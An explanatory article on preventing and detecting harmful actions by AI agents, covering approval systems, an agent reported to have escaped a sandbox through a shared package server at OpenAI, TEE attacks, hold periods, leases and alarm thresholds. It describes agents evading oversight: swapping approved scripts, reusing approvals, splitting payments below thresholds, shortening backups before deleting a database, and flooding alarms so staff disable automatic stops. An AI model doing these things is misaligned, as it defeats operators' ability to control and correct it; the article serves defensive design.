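If the agent needs a permission only occasionally, the company can require approval each time. The simplest method is to tell the model to ask first. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three language models that instruction and had them judge 150 cases five times each. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model took the words "please execute this" as approval and permitted every dangerous operation. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even with the models' randomness set to zero.

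Jing then moved the decision out of the model. The agent can submit an action in a fixed form, with an operation from a short list and full file paths, and a separate program approves or rejects it. The first version approved only a description of the action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents and run the new version. Approval now covers a hash of the exact file that will run. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval valid for a single use raised this to 100%.

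In a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time with no protection and 7.7% of the time with the full system. Without the system's last layer, a sandbox run by the operating system, attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time. The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Jing worked alone and built both the system and the test, so someone else should repeat the test. The benchmark used a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 7.6% succeeded, but many individual cases had different outcomes than in the benchmark.

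A success rate of 7.7% is not reassuring if the agent can keep trying. If it picks ten attacks at random from a set like this, there is about a 55% chance that at least one works. On average, though, it would be refused 12 times before its first success, so a company that alerts someone at the first refusal has a good chance of catching the agent before it does any harm.

Approval is only as reliable as whoever gives it. People can be persuaded, and an analysis that Jing quotes warns that agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another. OpenAI's coding product offers a second model that checks any action needing extra permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. In early tests on runs from the Hugging Face attack, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it reviewed.

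OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is consistent with Jing's result. Instructions can greatly reduce how often a model tries something, but the company still needs a barrier to stop the remaining attempts.

### Why network isolation failed in July 2026

OpenAI relied on network isolation to keep its agents off the internet. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and the network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, the shared package server. Blocking an agent's direct internet access does not isolate it if it can take over a shared machine that still has access.

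OpenAI concluded that companies should never assume any single control is fully robust. It is now putting two layers of network limits around risky work, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. If each layer stops 99% of attempts and the layers fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets through, but the figure stays close to one in 100 if both layers allow traffic to the same vulnerable server.

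### Protected hardware

On an ordinary server, an agent with administrator rights can usually read any key in memory, including the one used to sign the log. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area that a processor creates for a program, with encrypted memory that even the operating system should not be able to read. The processor can also sign a statement, called an *attestation*, that identifies the program running there. A company could keep its signing key, or the program that approves actions, in a TEE on the same machine as the agent.

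In 2025 researchers broke the main TEE designs by tapping the connection between processor and memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that does this on servers with current DDR5 memory. Intel's chips always encrypt the same data to the same output, so the researchers could match outputs to known values and work out a key that Intel's attestations depend on. With that key, they could forge an attestation for a program that had no protection.

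The attack required physical access to the server and a modified operating-system kernel. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes, while a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says it takes 15. The post says the only remaining obstacles are guards and locked doors at the data centre.

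| Attack | Access needed | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | A device that reads the memory connection | Intel considers it out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | A device that redirects memory traffic | The same, though an integrity mode on newer Intel chips helps |
| TEE.fail (2025) | A device at a memory slot and a modified kernel | Intel considers it out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
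| StackWarp (2026) | Software on the host machine, with two threads sharing a processor core | AMD released patches |

Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with direct access to the hardware. It maintains that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Schneier objects that these designs are supposed to protect against physical access.

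Who is right depends on who might tamper with the records. An AI agent can't plug a device into a memory slot without a person's help, so a TEE in a guarded data centre still protects against it. But if a company wants to prove to a regulator that it has not altered its own agent's records, the company is the suspect, and it has the physical access needed to attack the TEE.

Software-only attacks are a more direct concern with agents. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, in *StackWarp*, present a software attack on AMD's protected virtual machines. Theobald (2026), in *StackWarp*, explains that the attack disrupts the processor's record of where a program should resume, letting an attacker skip a password check or take over the protected machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips. It also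 describes earlier attacks by the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines. In July, the agents at OpenAI gained full control of the machine underneath their sandbox, so an agent could plausibly get the access such attacks need.

Even an unbroken TEE only keeps the agent from stealing the key. If the protected program signs every payment order from the agent's account, the agent can make payments without stealing the key.

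### The market access rule

In 2010 the SEC, the US markets regulator, had to choose between prevention and detection for trading programs. Some brokers let customers send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's name. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (SEC, 2010) gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

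The rule requires automatic checks that reject a bad order before it reaches the market. Several of its details would suit AI agents too:

- The limit applies to a customer's total exposure. A broker can split a $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it can't raise one share because the customer has not used the others.
- The checks count orders when the customer enters them. One commenter wanted to block further orders only after completed trades had passed the limit, but the SEC decided that exposure builds up too quickly for that.
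- The checks must also catch orders with an implausible price or size and apparent duplicates.
- The broker must control the checks itself, with narrow exceptions, and can't just rely on a customer's assurances.

The SEC still lets brokers check for some offences, such as fraud and market manipulation, after a trade, and this surveillance doesn't have to be immediate. That seems sensible, because manipulation is often visible only in a pattern of trades that each look normal.

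The rule was already in force in 2012, but Knight Capital had not connected its account limit to the program that sent its orders.

### Hold periods

Most stock orders would be useless after an hour's wait, so brokers need checks that take a fraction of a second. Many of an agent's actions can wait much longer. A *hold period*, H, is a deliberate delay between the agent's request and the moment it takes effect. If

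H > D + R,

with D measured from the request, staff can cancel the action before it does anything. The company can keep the same log, alerts and engineer, and what used to be after-the-fact detection now comes before the effect. With the 35-minute D + R of the earlier estimate, a one-hour hold would normally be enough. Because D and R vary, the company should base H on its slow incidents, such as an alert at four o'clock on a Sunday morning.

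A hold on deletion works only if the deletion request itself triggers the alert. A rule that checks for missing data will find nothing during the hold, because the data are still there. The agent must also be unable to shorten the hold or approve its own request.

Delaying a deletion can reveal its effects before it becomes permanent. When an AWS customer schedules the deletion of an encryption key, AWS disables the key at once but destroys it only after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. Any program that still needs the key stops working, and someone may complain in time for the company to restore the key. This catches mistakes that no detection rule covers, but it interrupts the programs that depend on the key.

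A time-locked transfer uses two keys. The agent's key can start a payment, which then waits for, say, 24 hours. A second key, which the agent has never had, can only cancel the payment. Someone who stole the second key could block payments but couldn't take any money.

### Challenge windows on blockchains

*Optimistic rollups* depend on hold periods for their security. They process transactions cheaply outside a main blockchain, such as Ethereum, and post the results to it. The main chain accepts each result without checking it but treats it as final only after a *challenge window*, typically about a week.

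1. The rollup's operator processes a batch of transactions and posts a hash of the resulting balances, backed by a deposit.
2. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published transactions.
3. A watcher who gets a different hash challenges the result. In a common design, the two sides repeatedly halve the disputed calculation until they find the first step on which they disagree. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. The main chain then carries out that one step itself.
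4. The losing side forfeits its deposit. If nobody proves fraud before the window closes, the result becomes final and users can withdraw their money.

The window is long partly because a challenger has to get messages onto the main chain, and an attacker may try to block them by flooding the chain. One honest watcher is enough to catch fraud, but if fraud never happens, watching costs money and earns nothing, so each watcher is tempted to leave it to the others. If five watchers each independently skip half of the results, about 3% go unchecked.

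An AI agent's actions are harder to judge than a balance, which a computer can check by repeating the calculation. No calculation can establish whether a company wanted its test database deleted, so a challenge to an agent's request usually needs a person, or a model that may be wrong, to decide it.

If nobody is paying attention, a held action goes ahead once the hold ends, while an action that needs approval does not. Requiring approval is therefore safer for an action that could ruin the company, even if some legitimate work has to wait over a weekend.

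### What it costs to hold requests

The average number of pending requests is their arrival rate multiplied by the hold period. If an agent makes 100 requests an hour and each waits an hour, an average of 100 are pending at any time.

| Requests held per hour | Hold period | Always pending |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour | 100 |
| 100 | 48 hours | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 2 |
| 2 | 48 hours | 96 |

The delays add up if each step depends on the one before. A task of 20 steps takes at least 20 hours if every step waits an hour. Reviewing 100 requests an hour, at ten minutes each, would also keep about 17 people busy.

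The company can reduce reviewing time and delays by holding only irreversible actions, since it can repair the others afterwards. If two in every 100 requests are irreversible, one reviewer needs 20 minutes an hour to check them, and a 20-step task with one irreversible step takes little more than an hour. The company can then use a longer hold for the actions that need one.

But the software has to identify which actions are irreversible. If the agent makes two irreversible requests an hour, it makes 48 a day. If the software mislabels 5% of them as reversible, two or three a day take effect immediately. An agent that looks for mislabelled actions will find more of them than it would by chance.

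An agent can also combine steps that are harmless on their own. Suppose it first changes a setting so that the company keeps backups for one hour instead of 30 days. The software allows the change because anyone can change the setting back. Two hours later, when no backup is left, the agent deletes the database. The software also classes this step as reversible because backups are on its list. To catch this, the software would have to check just before each deletion that a backup exists and will outlast the response time.

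The agent could also avoid a hold by keeping each payment below the threshold. If the company holds only payments over €50, 200 payments of €49 move €9,800 without any delay. A limit on the total, the SEC's solution for brokers, works here too. If the software lets through at most €1,000 an hour without a hold, spread evenly, a D + R of 35 minutes limits the loss to about €583, however small the payments are. The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together. With separate limits, 1,200 agents, about as many as shared the message board in July, could move €1.2 million an hour.

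### Stopping the agent automatically

A hold still relies on somebody to cancel the request, whereas tamper-responding hardware acts automatically. The wire-mesh device in the first section erases its keys as soon as a sensor trips. Erasing a 32-byte key takes much less time than erasing a terabyte of data encrypted with it, and it makes the data just as unreadable. If the owner has no copy of the key, though, a false alarm makes the data permanently unreadable. Revoking an AI agent's credentials is a milder equivalent because the company can issue new ones.

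Software can also stop the agent when a signal fails to arrive. Suppose the agent's credentials last five minutes, and a separate server renews them only if the log's latest witnessed checkpoint is less than ten minutes old. If the agent cuts the log's connection to hide what it is doing, its credentials expire within 15 minutes, even if nobody notices the gap or sends a command. Distributed systems engineers call such an expiring permission a *lease* and use it because a disconnected machine can't receive an order to stop.

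The disadvantage is that any fault in the witness also stops the agent. A witness that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A company may be tempted to keep the agent running during outages, but then an attacker can bypass the witness by causing one. Jing includes 32 such faults in the benchmark, such as a missing rule file or a log that can't accept new entries, to test whether the system refuses to act when its safeguards are broken.

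OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. This would help if an engineer slept through an alert, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when staff responded and let the run continue.

Leases also help with copies that nobody remembers. OpenAI says that by 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of models behind the attack was shut down. But on 29 July they shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. If that version had depended on a lease, it would have lost access without anyone having to find it.

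### How certain an alarm has to be

An automatic stop needs a rule for which alarms should trigger it. Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, L the loss that stopping would avoid, and C the cost of a false stop. Ignoring the alarm costs p × L on average, and stopping costs (1 − p) × C. Stopping is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as

p > C/(L + C).

For L = $1 million and C = $10,000, the threshold is 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%. The engineer's rule in an earlier section also included the cost of stopping when the alarm was true, but the difference is negligible at such low thresholds.

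Raw alerts often don't reach even a threshold as low as 1%. In the earlier example, one alert in 1,001 was real, so p was about 0.1%. Stopping at every alert would cost $10 million a day in false stops to prevent $1 million in harm. If the software instead only removes the agent's permission to write, at a cost of $500 per false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.05%. The 1,000 false alarms then cost $500,000 a day, which is worth paying to avoid a $1 million loss.

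L includes only what a stop can still prevent. Ten seconds into the PocketOS incident, L was close to zero because the deletion had already finished. An alarm about a preparatory step can therefore justify a stop at a much lower p than an alarm about the final step.

An agent that knows the rule could provoke false stops. Suppose one alarm in 20 is real, so that p is 5% and an automatic stop is clearly worthwhile. If the agent sets off another 80 harmless alarms for every 20, p falls to 1% and the automatic stop becomes barely worthwhile. Staff who are tired of restarting the agent could then justify turning the automatic stop off, and may do so. The agent could also want to be stopped, for example if the stop would shut down a security program that shares the same account.

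Staff can partly prevent this by counting alarms separately for each agent and stopping only the agent responsible. An agent that keeps causing false alarms is either faulty or hostile, and both are good reasons to stop it. The method fails if an agent can set off alarms in another's name, as it could with a shared password like the one at OpenAI.

### Evidence first or prevention first

People who would spend on evidence first can point out that barriers such as OpenAI's network limits and AMD's protected machines failed in ways their builders had not foreseen. With a good record, staff can discover a route that nobody thought to block and identify which barrier failed. Jing found four faults in the approval system by attacking it, and none by reviewing the design.

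Prevention also hinders the agent when it is behaving well. A system that refuses 11.1% of legitimate tasks is a poor choice for a company whose agent edits documents with a snapshot saved after every step, because the company can let the agent work, read the log and restore whatever goes wrong.

One reason to put prevention first is that some harms finish before anyone can respond. Better evidence would not have helped during the nine-second incident at PocketOS, and in the SEC's example each second of delay adds $6 million in orders. More harms will fall into this group as agents get faster, but keeping an agent from obtaining a permission works as well against a fast agent as against a slow one.

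Evidence also depends on prevention. A tamper-evident log is useful only if the agent can't write to the machine that stores the checkpoints, so even a company that starts with evidence must first block that access. The log may also be missing records without the company knowing. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at once, it silently lost 9.66% of the records, and with eight programs it lost 31.32%.

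Both sides could accept strict barriers around a few irreversible actions and good records for everything else. They would still disagree about whether a company can list all those actions before an agent finds one it missed.
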